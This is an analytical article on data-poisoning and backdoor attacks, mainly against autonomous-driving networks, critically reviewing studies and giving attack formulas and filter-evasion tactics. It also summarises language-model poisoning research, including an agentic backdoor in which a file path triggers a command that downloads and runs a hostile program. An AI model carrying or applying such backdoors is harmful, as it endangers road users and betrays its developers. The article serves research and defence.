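*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that label flipping visibly lowered scores on ordinary tests. Backdoors had attack success rates between 96.7 and 100 per cent but changed accuracy on clean handwritten digits by at most 1.15 percentage points. Small grey images of digits and clothes are easy material, however, and a sticker of a few pixels covers a larger share of such an image than it would of a street scene.

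Clean-label backdoors need more poisoned samples, because the attacker can only put the cue on samples that already belong to the chosen category. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports success rates of 48 and 1.8 per cent for two such attacks when 10 per cent of the category was poisoned, and its main tests used 50 per cent. At that level, an attacker using a yellow sticker would need it on half of all the speed-limit signs in the collection. Other tasks seem to be much easier to poison. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), the attacker gained almost complete control over a policy trained by imitation when correctly labelled frames with a small red patch made up only 2.31 per cent of the data.

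### Feature collision and gradient matching

Feature collision aims at a single input and needs no cue. It exploits the fact that the early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer draws the boundaries between categories using those numbers alone. Call the features of an image φ(x). The attacker starts with an ordinary speed-limit picture x_b and looks for a poisoned picture x_p that solves

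x_p = arg min over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β · ‖x − x_b‖²

The first term is small when the picture's features are close to those of the target, the stop sign x_t. The second is small when its pixels are close to those of the speed-limit picture, and β sets the balance between the two. The resulting picture, x_p, looks like a speed-limit sign, so a person labels it correctly. When the developer fine-tunes the last layer, that layer learns to put x_p on the speed-limit side of the boundary. The stop sign has almost the same features, so it falls on that side too, even though its photograph was never in the training set.

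The attacker has to know φ. Cinà and colleagues add that the method works only in fine-tuning, and only if the developer leaves the layers that compute the features unchanged, because updating them separates the features of the two pictures. A later variant, the Convex Polytope attack, relaxes the need to know φ. The attacker uses several substitute networks to make several poisoned pictures whose features surround the target's, so that φ(x_t) is roughly a weighted average of them. If a linear last layer puts all of the poisoned pictures on the speed-limit side, it must put any such average there too. Zhao and colleagues report a 50 per cent success rate against networks the attacker couldn't inspect, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned.

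Gradient matching instead targets the correction steps of training, which depend on the slope of the loss, also called the gradient. Using a trained network, the attacker computes the gradient that would teach it the wrong answer:

g_t = ∇_θ ℓ( f_θ(x_t), y_adv )

Uploading the stop sign with the label "speed limit 80" would produce this gradient, but an annotator could spot the label. So the attacker makes small changes to the pixels of correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient, g_p, points in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two:

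cos(g_p, g_t) = (g_p · g_t) / (‖g_p‖ · ‖g_t‖)

A value close to 1 means that every correction the developer makes on these pictures also pushes the network towards misreading the stop sign. Geiping and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 as Witches' Brew. The attacker needs a network to compute gradients, but it doesn't have to be the victim's. Cinà and colleagues describe how an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute network and use the resulting poison against the real target, although it isn't guaranteed to work there.

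Both methods depend on exact pixel values. Somebody staging a scene with a dummy and a parked van cannot control these, because light, distance and video compression alter the picture each time. The methods suit an attacker with an altered car, who can replace frames before the upload. If that attacker has also extracted the network's weights, as the Berlin researchers showed was possible on a Tesla, they have φ and can compute the gradients. However, both φ and the gradients are specific to the network now on the road, and the next round of training may start from different weights.

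### A steering example

A simple calculation shows why a cue makes such a difference. Suppose that a network learns steering angles from human drivers, and that many clips show practically the same bend, for which the correct angle is y degrees. In a share p of these clips, an attacker has shifted the label by 10 degrees. If nothing in the picture distinguishes the false clips from the honest ones, the network has to give the same answer c for all of them. Under squared loss, training minimises

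(1 − p) · (c − y)² + p · (c − y − 10)²

Setting the slope with respect to c to zero gives c = y + 10p. With 1 per cent of the clips poisoned, the car steers 0.1 degrees too far, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary steering errors. To shift the steering by 2 degrees, the attacker would need to poison a fifth of the clips. These results depend on the loss function. If training minimised the absolute error instead, the best value of c would be the median label, which does not change while fewer than half of the labels are false.

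Now suppose that every false clip has a yellow post at the roadside and no honest clip does. A flexible enough network can then reduce the loss to zero by answering y for the bend without the post and y + 10 for the bend with it. These answers don't depend on the share p, so even one false clip in ten thousand could in principle teach the network the full 10-degree shift, if training continued long enough for the network to fit that clip.

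Ordinary tests miss this backdoor because their clips of the bend have no yellow post, and the network gives the right angle for those clips. Drawing test clips at random from the poisoned collection would not help, because the few clips with a post would have the attacker's labels and the test would count the wrong angle as correct.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a similar case, also under squared loss, for a single artificial neuron that separates two categories. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only with the square of the poisoned share, so small shares barely affect it. If the network's features are fixed, an attack with a hundredth of the poison needs a cue ten times as strong. If the network learns its features from the data, as modern networks do, a cue about three times as strong is enough. In a test on handwritten digits with 1 per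 cent poison and the same cue, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with a learned feature and 15 per cent without. The experiments didn't go below 1 per cent, so the results are only theoretical for the much smaller shares that are likely in a fleet.

Honest clips can help the attacker. If the collection had only staged clips of this bend, all with the post, the extra 10 degrees could be due to either the bend or the post. The extra angle can be written as a + b·s, where a is the part due to the bend, b is the part due to the post, and s is 1 if the post is present and 0 if it is not. The staged clips establish only that a + b = 10. Honest clips of the same bend without the post establish that a = 0, so b must be 10.

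*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding correctly labelled data can strengthen the effect of poisoned samples. In one experiment, a small network was trained on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch was put on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called 9.8 per cent of them a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5 per cent. Clarke and colleagues propose that the network could at first simply learn to call the digits 0 to 4 a 7, but that after the addition only the patch explained the false labels.

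The same thing happened in a language model, where 5,000 poisoned examples had no measurable effect until the researchers mixed in clean ones of the same kind. A manufacturer that tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

### Why rare situations are easier to poison

The share p in the steering example refers to clips of one situation, not the whole collection. The difference is large for rare situations. Suppose that a manufacturer has 1,000,000 honest clips, of which 2,000 show a deer on a wet road at night, and an attacker adds 100 staged clips of the same situation. Because the situation is rare and dangerous, engineers also sample clips of it 50 times as often as other clips during training.

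| Measured against | Poisoned samples | All samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 100 | 1,000,100 | 0.01% |
| Clips of the situation | 100 | 2,100 | 4.8% |
| Training with 50-fold sampling | 5,000 | 1,103,000 | 0.45% |

If the false labels are 10 degrees off and no cue marks the staged clips, the network will steer about 0.48 degrees wrong whenever there is a deer on a wet road. The extra sampling doesn't change that figure, because it multiplies honest and staged deer clips equally. But the network trains on each staged clip 50 times as often, which gives it many more chances to learn an unusual cue. Clips of deer on wet roads also make up nearly a tenth of its training, up from about 0.2 per cent.

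In preliminary tests for *RPP* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned samples, poisoning 0.3 per cent of an image dataset gave an attack success rate above 95 per cent. The dataset was extremely unbalanced, meaning that some categories had far fewer examples than others. Engineers therefore need to calculate the poisoned share separately for each situation they train on.

### Does the number or the share matter?

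The main evidence that the share of poison doesn't determine an attack's success comes from language models. If it did, a manufacturer could protect itself by collecting more honest data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase.

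The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack. The steering example suggests that this is because clean documents do not contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them does not train the model to stop responding to it.

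Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. The number determined whether a backdoor took hold, and none did with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The complexity of the cue also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested a backdoor that activated only if several given strings all appeared in the text. With ten strings, most training runs failed to learn the rule even from 10,000 samples.

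It is doubtful that any such number applies to driving networks. A trigger phrase is the same string every time, but a yellow post looks different in rain, at dusk or from 40 metres away, and the network has to recognise it in all of these conditions. The text around the phrase also varied between the poisoned documents, whereas the 1,200 frames in a two-minute clip at ten frames a second all show one street in one light. The network therefore learns much less from them than from 1,200 separate scenes. Driving networks also often have to locate objects as well as name them, a task on which backdoors have had mixed results.

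*BadDet+* (2026) tested backdoor attacks on object detectors using traffic-sign images, with the trigger in random positions. Poisoning more of the data often did not make the attacks more successful. Existing attacks that make an object disappear were ineffective unless the attacker could also interfere with the training procedure. An existing attack that changes an object's category worked on only two architectures, and only when more than half of the data was poisoned. The attack in *CIS-BA* (2025) needed far less poisoned data. Its trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and on the detector YOLOv3 the success rate levelled off once 0.9 per cent of the training samples contained it. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tested a model that combines images and text, the image triggers that did poorly with 1 per cent of the data poisoned all worked reliably at about 5 per cent.

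None of these three image studies separates the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the dataset, because adding poison to a dataset of fixed size raises both. Separating them for camera data would require an experiment like that of Souly and colleagues, with a fixed number of staged clips and a growing number of ordinary ones. Until someone runs one, I think a manufacturer should not rely on the size of its collection for protection, and capping the number of clips per car seems safer.

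### What survives retraining

Manufacturers retrain their networks regularly, but whether this removes the poison depends on what they retrain and which clips they use. If the attack doesn't rely on a cue, more honest data dilutes it. For example, if the fleet records another 2,000 honest clips of deer on wet roads, the staged share of such clips falls from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent, and the steering error falls from 0.48 to 0.24 degrees.

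A backdoor is more durable, because new honest clips without the cue hardly affect what the network does when the cue is present. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps and saw the attack success rate decline slowly. How quickly it declined depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, in a way they could not explain.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a longer sequence of training. They trained language models on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then put them through three rounds of clean training that turned them into agents able to run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which was meant to make the model produce a command that downloads and runs a hostile program. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters,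 produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0 per cent of the test prompts after the first clean round and for 92.7 per cent after the last. Allowing only one attempt per prompt would give lower figures. When the trigger was a rare sequence of characters instead, the figure after the last round, again with 32 attempts, was only 10.5 per cent.

With the file path as the trigger, smaller models retained less of the backdoor, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain rare associations through later training. If that also holds for driving networks, moving to a bigger network would make old poison harder to remove.

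At the other extreme, the effect of feature collision gradually wears off if the developer retrains the whole network on new clean data, according to Zhao and colleagues.

Retraining from random parameters erases everything the old network had learned, but if the poisoned clips are still in the archive, the new network learns from them again. The new network may even turn out worse. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that staged clips that had no effect in one round could produce a backdoor in the next, once the fleet has supplied enough honest clips of the same situation for contrast.

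Recordings from honest contributors weaken a backdoor if they contain the cue and are labeled correctly, as when other cars pass the blue bins without braking. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor therefore needs a cue that other cars rarely record but that somebody can easily put up later at the target junction.

Auto-labelling can preserve an error even after engineers have deleted the poisoned clips. If the poisoned network has already labelled new recordings, some of its mistakes are now labels on clips that nobody tampered with. Engineers would have to find out which version of the network labelled each clip and relabel the affected ones.

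## Experiments on driving and sensor data

Much of the evidence on poisoning comes from experiments on small photographs, handwritten digits and text. Researchers have run fewer experiments on driving tasks, such as reading traffic lights or finding the lane, and these assume attackers with very different powers. In one, the attacker controls only some billboards, while in most of the others the attacker can write directly into the training set. Someone who only stages scenes on the road, for example with a dummy cyclist and a parked van, can't do that.

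### Billboards beside traffic lights

In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify traffic lights as red, yellow or green in one town in CARLA, a driving simulator. They then retrained it in a second CARLA town, where the lights looked different. The attacker controlled electronic billboards beside some of the lights in the second town but had no access to the recordings, the labels or the network. The researchers assumed that people label the recordings honestly.

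During retraining, the billboards showed a dog when the traffic light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. After retraining, the attacker swapped the pictures, so that the cat appeared at green, the fish at red and the dog at yellow.

The second town had 37 lights and supplied 12,400 images of each colour. The simulated car recorded 60 images a second whenever it was within 35 metres of a light, so each light contributed about 1,000 images, or 17 seconds of driving. Before retraining, the network correctly classified 99.57 per cent of the test images in the first town but only 65.51 per cent in the second. Retraining on unpoisoned data raised its accuracy in the second town to 98.25 per cent. Those test images also contained billboards, so the billboards alone did not make the network misclassify the lights.

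Accuracy was much lower when the network had trained with the synchronised billboards and the attacker then swapped the pictures:

| Lights with billboards in training | Share of lights | Accuracy at the same lights | Accuracy at all lights | Accuracy with billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
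| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | – | 35% |

The attack also worked at lights that had no billboard during training. Patel and colleagues present the fourth column as a test at new locations, but they label it "all locations" in their plot, so it probably mixes lights with and without billboards in training. If so, and if every light supplied equally many images, accuracy at the lights without billboards in training was at most about three percentage points higher than the value in that column. The network had learned to associate the pictures with the colours wherever the pictures appeared, so an attacker could poison three junctions and cause errors at a fourth.

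Honest labelling did not prevent the attack because the labels and the billboards always agreed. As a simplification, suppose the network gives a colour *a* points if the lamp shows it and *b* points if the billboard shows the matching animal, then picks the colour with the most points. At a light with a billboard, the right colour gets *a* + *b* points in training, so a network with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9 does as well there as one with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1. The ordinary lights only require *a* to be large enough to pick out the right colour when there is no billboard. Once the attacker swaps the pictures, the right colour gets *a* points and a wrong one gets *b*, so the network makes a mistake whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Recordings in which the lamp and the billboard disagreed would have taught the network to ignore the billboard, but the attacker made sure the training data contained none.

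The network's poor start in the second town probably also helped the attacker. It got about a third of the lights wrong when retraining began, unlike a network that already recognises speed-limit signs. A large, bright picture of a dog may have been easier for it to learn than an unfamiliar lamp a few pixels wide.

Developers often retrain only the last layers of a network, so Patel and colleagues also tested partial retraining, with 18 poisoned lights. Retraining fewer parameters reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Accuracy at the poisoned lights fell to 73.7 per cent when they retrained 21 per cent of the parameters, to 65.7 per cent when they retrained 42 per cent, and to 62.4 per cent when they retrained all of them. The attack worked about as well with other pictures on the billboards as with the animals.

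The network must still have used the lamps in many of the images, even though its result for all 37 lights resembles guessing among three colours. Every billboard in that test showed a wrong answer, so a network that relied on billboards alone would have scored zero. Such a network would have classified green as red, red as yellow and yellow as green. The swap did not test the most dangerous error, mistaking red for green, because no billboard displayed the green picture at a red light. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish between types of error, so stopping at green counts the same as treating red as yellow.

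On a real street, the attacker would have to rent or install screens at several junctions, keep them in step with the signals for as long as cars were recording, and avoid arousing suspicion with the fish on the screens. BMW's published triggers target near misses and hard braking, so most ordinary stops at a light would produce no clip. Tesla's fleet learning clips suit the attack better, since the company uses them partly to recognise traffic light positions. A carmaker would also retrain on far more than 37 lights. The experiment increased the number and the share of poisoned lights together, so it does not show whether poisoning three junctions among ten thousand would affect the model.

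### Cones, mud and lane markings

Lane detection finds lane boundaries in camera images so that the car can steer by them. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor triggered by two traffic cones close together on the neighbouring lane, one upright and one on its side. They found no such pair in common traffic datasets. An attacker can set one up in a minute, and most drivers would not find it suspicious.

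The researchers used TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 training images of roads. They pasted the cones into 20 to 100 of these images and redrew the lane boundary to lead into the next lane. They assumed an attacker who works for a data vendor or labelling company and does not know which kind of network the victim will train.

The researchers then trained four lane detectors that work in different ways. They measured error as the angle between two lines from the car, one to the true end of the lane and one to the predicted end. Without the cones, the poisoned networks were off by 0.5 to 2.8 degrees, about the same as unpoisoned ones. With the cones, 20 poisoned images produced average errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees, depending on the network. Using 100 poisoned images raised the range only to between 20.8 and 25.4 degrees. A car that holds a course 25 degrees off for ten metres ends up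 4.7 metres to the side, which is more than the width of a lane.

Twenty images are only 0.55 per cent of the training set, and a person could stage twenty scenes with real cones. Producing the false lane boundaries would be harder. In a system that learns from the driver's path, an attacker might do so by steering left at every pair of cones, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

They also built a version in which the annotations look correct. Before training, software shrinks each camera image to the size that the network accepts, and some methods of shrinking calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. An attacker who changes just those pixels can hide a second picture inside the first. The annotator sees a right-hand bend without cones and labels it correctly. After shrinking, the network sees a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand one. To make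 such an image x′, the attacker solves

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x_0‖ + ‖scale(x′) − x_1‖

where x_0 is the harmless picture, x_1 is the small picture of the other bend with the cones, and scale is the shrinking function. The first term keeps the change invisible to a person, and the second makes the hidden picture appear.

The resulting backdoors caused average errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. The attacker has to know which function shrinks the images, but only a few are common, so the attacker can make poisoned images for each. As with feature collision, the attack needs exact pixel values, which staged scenes cannot supply. Even if the attacker altered a car to submit them, the values seem unlikely to survive video compression intact.

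Han and colleagues tested both versions on the road, with a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned vehicle. At one bend the smaller vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, drove left and hit roadside trees. Real cones activated the backdoor in these tests, but the researchers had added the poison to the training set digitally. They report the drives in pictures and videos and give no success rate, so the tests show that the backdoor can work outdoors but not how often it does.

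A cue with a fixed shape and position is likely to fail in different light or from another angle. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore used a cue with no fixed shape. Spots of mud on the road or lens activate their backdoor, Bad-LANE. In digital and physical tests, its attack success rate was on average 25.15 per cent higher than that of the earlier methods they compared.

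Mud has a drawback as a trigger because it is common on car cameras. Correctly labelled clips from other muddy cars would teach the network to ignore mud, and any car with a dirty lens could activate the backdoor before the attacker intended. A manufacturer might then find the fault through customer complaints. The cones are a less reliable trigger in changing conditions, but they are much rarer in unpoisoned data.

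### Predicting where other cars will go

A car also has to predict how other vehicles will move. The networks for this task usually receive positions and a map instead of camera images, so a sticker or a cone cannot serve as a backdoor trigger. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) instead used a slightly unusual two-second path driven by the vehicle nearest to the victim's car. Given this path, the poisoned network predicts a false continuation, for example that the vehicle will turn towards the victim's car.

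On an unaltered map, the false continuation would make the vehicle appear to leave the road, so the attacker also moves the lane's points sideways until the false path follows the lane. The attacker chooses these shifts using a form of gradient matching. In the finished sample, the road and vehicle look plausible and the vehicle's future path fits both, so a person checking it would find no wrong label.

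The researchers poisoned 5 per cent of two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse, including about 10,300 of Argoverse's 206,000 training sequences. They counted an attack as successful if the average error over the predicted path grew by more than a metre, because a car in the middle of its lane has about a metre to spare on each side. The attack succeeded in 74 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the network. HiVT, the most accurate network on Argoverse, had an average error of 0.66 metres before poisoning. Afterwards it was 0.75 metres on ordinary traffic and 3.67 metres when the nearby vehicle followed the attacker's path.

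Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker does not know the victim's network. But the attacker has the whole training set and trains a different network on it to design the poison. When the attacker had only half of the data, the success rate fell from 91 to 86 per cent for HiVT and from 79 to 72 per cent for another network. The poisoned networks also became less accurate on clean data, so the carmaker would be more likely to notice the attack in ordinary tests.

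The paper also reports one series of tests that raises the number of attacking vehicles from one to four, and another that raises the poison budget from 5 to 50 per cent. The published success rates of the two series are identical to the second decimal for all four networks at every step. The four rates at the starting point should match, but the other twelve matches cannot plausibly be chance, and one series was presumably copied by mistake. The paper therefore offers little reliable evidence on how the attack's success rate changes with the budget, and it does not test budgets below 5 per cent.

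The map is the main obstacle to attacking a fleet. An attacker can drive oddly in front of other cars as often as they like, but they would have to break into the carmaker's systems to change the road's shape in its map data. The success measure is also generous, since it counts any extra error of more than a metre, even if it would not make the victim's car do anything dangerous.

Prediction, lane detection and traffic-light recognition are separate stages in these experiments. Some newer driving systems instead use an end-to-end planner, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path, or a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The closest result for end-to-end planners is the behavioural-cloning experiment with the red patch, and the closest for vision-language models is the set of image triggers in *BackdoorVLM*. Neither experiment used scenes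 staged in front of customers' cars.

### Augmentation does not reliably remove poison

Developers often enlarge a training set by making new samples from existing ones, which is called augmentation. Simple methods flip or rotate an image. More elaborate ones train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial samples and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Some researchers expected a GAN to clean up poisoned data by reproducing the features most samples share and dropping the rare poisoned ones.

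Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*. A point cloud, which is what a LiDAR sensor produces, is a set of points in space that trace the surfaces of objects. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of object, with 1,500 training samples of each. To poison a sample, they deleted a random half of its points and left the label unchanged. They compared a network trained on the original objects with one trained on objects generated by a GAN that had learned from the poisoned set.

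| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, original objects | Attack success rate, GAN objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

These rates understate the effect because Lazrag and colleagues divide the additional missed objects by all test objects, although only half of those belong to the attacked class. At a poisoning rate of 40 per cent, the network missed roughly 12 per cent of that class after training on the original objects and 35 per cent after training on GAN objects. The paper's other accuracy scores fit this reading.

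Lazrag and colleagues seem to have replaced the original objects of the attacked class with the GAN's, so the network never saw the undamaged 60 per cent directly. This may explain the amplification. A developer who adds artificial samples and keeps the real ones would probably lose less. Lazrag and colleagues did not test flips, rotations or other simple methods, and they cite earlier work in which augmentation weakened some backdoors at poisoning rates of 10 to 20 per cent. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that augmentation will clean its data, but it also has no reason to expect a threefold amplification every time.

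The data also differ from scans made on the road. The objects come from ModelNet, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, whereas a real LiDAR often records only the side of an object that faces it. If a van half hides a cyclist, the scan will lack many of the cyclist's points even without an attack.

### Sounds and traffic records

Microphones, like cameras and LiDAR, can supply training data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a single-author preprint, reports an attack on a network that classifies vehicles by sound. The recordings came from fixed microphones at junctions in Melbourne. Of about 9,600 clips, 8,100 were of cars and only 260 of trucks. Changing the label of 48 truck clips to "car" made the network misclassify 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

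Overall accuracy stays stable because an attack that affects only one class can lower it by at most that class's share of the test set. Trucks were 2.7 per cent of the recordings, so the network could misclassify every truck and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy. Engineers have to check the accuracy for each class to notice these errors.

The figure of 48 labels deserves more caution. It is 0.5 per cent of the whole collection but about 26 per cent of the 182 truck clips in the training set. The other 134 still had the right label, and a network that could tell trucks from cars should have favoured the majority. This network may not have been good at telling them apart, since a program that always answered "car" would score about 84 per cent. Dahme also reports a run with 192 flipped truck labels, ten more than the number of truck clips in the training set. Somebody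 should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its numbers, though the argument about β does not depend on them.

Traffic engineers use vehicle data too, to predict queues or recognise lane changes, for instance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, attacked a program that detects lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. The data came from NGSIM, a collection of vehicle movements on a US highway. The program was a linear support vector machine, which separates lane changes from ordinary driving with a straight line:

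w_1 · v + w_2 · h + b = 0

Here v is the sideways speed, h is the distance to the vehicle in front, and training finds w_1, w_2 and b. The original weights were −7.64 and −13.34. The attacker wanted to make them equal, which rotates the line, and did so by slightly changing four data points.

So few points can be enough because the position of the line depends mainly on the samples nearest to it, and changing a sample far from it usually has no effect. Deep networks have no such small set of decisive samples that an attacker could easily find, and the researchers leave these networks to future work. They also assume the attacker knows all of the training data and the exact learning method. The paper shows that the line moved, but not how many lane changes the program then missed.

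Reports on poisoning in traffic systems can make the threat to training look better documented than it is. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Ban, deliberately uses "data poisoning" to cover not only false training data but also false data that a system receives while making decisions, such as fake satellite positioning signals or a light that blinds a camera. It also found no research dedicated to attacks on data from pedestrians and cyclists.

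### Poisoning the alarm system

Carmakers can train networks to detect tampering in the data that vehicles send. Poisoning such an intrusion detector makes altered cars harder to find. Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025), in *LFD-IDS*, tested this with tyre temperatures, tyre pressures and locations from a fleet. They flipped 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the training labels, marking normal readings as attacks and attacks as normal. One of their two methods reduced the detector's accuracy from 99.96 per cent to about 67, 61 and 51 per cent, respectively.

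The scoring may account for much of this drop. If an attacker flips 30 per cent of the labels, a perfect detector's output will match only 70 per cent of them. With 40 and 50 per cent flipped, it will match 60 and 50 per cent. The reported accuracies are close to these values, and two of the results on test data are identical to the final results on the poisoned training data, so it is unclear how much worse the detector actually became. The published pseudocode also gives the same steps for both attack methods, although their results differed.

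A car owner could not realistically flip 30 per cent of the labels. Pooranian and colleagues assume that attackers can change only the data of vehicles they control, so if every vehicle sends a similar amount, an attacker would need to control nearly a third of the fleet. An intruder in the carmaker's cloud could flip that many labels, but would probably have more useful things to change.

The tampering that the detector was meant to find was also artificial. Extreme values, such as tyre pressures far outside the usual range, were inserted into normal readings. Sorting the readings into two groups and relabelling them by group brought accuracy back above 99.8 per cent, which is not surprising with such obvious outliers. If an attacker reported pressures only slightly too low, the false readings would be harder to distinguish from those caused by a slow puncture.

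### Access, scale and real vehicles

The table gives the smallest poison budget for which each study reports a clear effect, except for the augmentation study, where it gives the largest.

| Study | Task and data | What the attacker can do | Poison budget | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Traffic lights, CARLA | Control billboards | 3 of 37 lights | Accuracy 77% instead of 98.25% | Simulator |
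| Han and colleagues | Lane detection, TuSimple | Change images and labels | 20 of 3,626 images | Direction wrong by 16 to 25 degrees | Stored images; two real vehicles |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Trajectories, nuScenes and Argoverse | Read the dataset and add altered samples | 5% | 74 to 91% of predictions worse by over a metre | Stored data |
| Lazrag and colleagues | 3D shapes, ModelNet | Change samples | 40% | About 35% of a class missed with GAN objects | Stored data |
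| Dahme | Vehicle sounds, Melbourne | Change labels | 48 labels | 95.7% of trucks called cars | Stored data |
| Wang and colleagues | Lane changes, NGSIM | Know everything and change samples | 4 data points | Decision line turned | Stored data |
| Pooranian and colleagues | Intrusion detection, tyre and location data | Change labels | 30% of labels | Accuracy about 67%, perhaps a scoring effect | Stored data |

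Only the billboard attack required nothing beyond physical access, and that experiment was run in a simulator. The researchers placed the cones on a real road, but only after editing the training images on a computer. The other attacks in the table changed stored data or labels, so their results are more relevant to threats from dishonest annotators or suppliers than from drivers. An annotator could alter 20 images or 48 labels in a morning.

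None of the seven experiments ran at production scale. The largest training set had 206,000 sequences of positions, and the lane detectors were trained on fewer than 4,000 images. The small poisoning budgets in the table might be too small for a collection of millions of clips, or they might still be enough, as they were in language models when the amount of clean text grew.

The experiments also leave out the steps between the street and the training set. No poisoned sample had to set off a collection trigger, survive compression and deduplication, or get past an annotator who might question it. Each step could remove poison, although selection for rare scenes could also concentrate it. A manufacturer could measure these effects with its own test cars. Its engineers could set up the cones on twenty roads, steer left at each pair, put the clips through the usual selection and labelling, and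 then test the retrained network on a closed track.

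## Detecting poisoned samples

Most of the driving experiments trained on the poisoned data without filtering it first. A filter scores each sample for how suspicious it looks, then removes the highest-scoring samples or sends them to a person. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean samples it flags. Researchers usually measure these rates on small photographs, with at least 1 per cent of the images poisoned. A filter that does well in these tests may be of little use to a carmaker with 100 poisoned clips among a million.

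### Loss and distance

Engineers can look for samples that the trained network fits badly. In the steering example without a cue, 1 per cent of the clips had labels 10 degrees off, and the network learned an angle 0.1 degrees from the correct one. The squared loss is 0.01 for a correctly labelled clip and 98.01 for a mislabelled one, so sorting by loss puts the mislabelled clips at the top. But if every mislabelled clip shows a yellow post, a flexible network fits both kinds of clip with a loss close to zero. A loss filter can therefore catch label flips without a cue and miss a backdoor in the same collection.

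Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, including a loss filter. Each filter estimates what normal data look like from the whole labelled training set, then discards a fixed share of each class, such as the 5 per cent with the highest anomaly scores.

| Filter | Score of a sample x with label y | A high score means that the sample is |
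|---|---|---|
| Distance | ‖x − μ_y‖ | far from the mean of its class |
| Slab | abs( (μ_1 − μ_2) · (x − μ_y) ) | far from that mean along the line between the two classes |
| Loss | ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) | badly fitted by a model trained on the unfiltered data |
| SVD | ‖x − Px‖ | largely outside the main directions in which the data vary |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | isolated |

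Here μ_y is the mean of class y, μ_1 and μ_2 are the means of the two classes, and P projects a sample onto the main directions of variation.

Koh and colleagues found that none of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters, so they built new ones that did. To pass the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker puts many poisoned samples in the same place. Six identical samples are each other's nearest neighbours and score zero, however far they lie from everything else. A few extra samples hardly move a class mean, so for the distance and slab filters the attacker searches for the most damaging samples whose scores stay below the threshold. For the loss filter, the attacker first chooses parameters that would make the model perform badly, then looks for samples that have low loss under those parameters and also lead training towards them.

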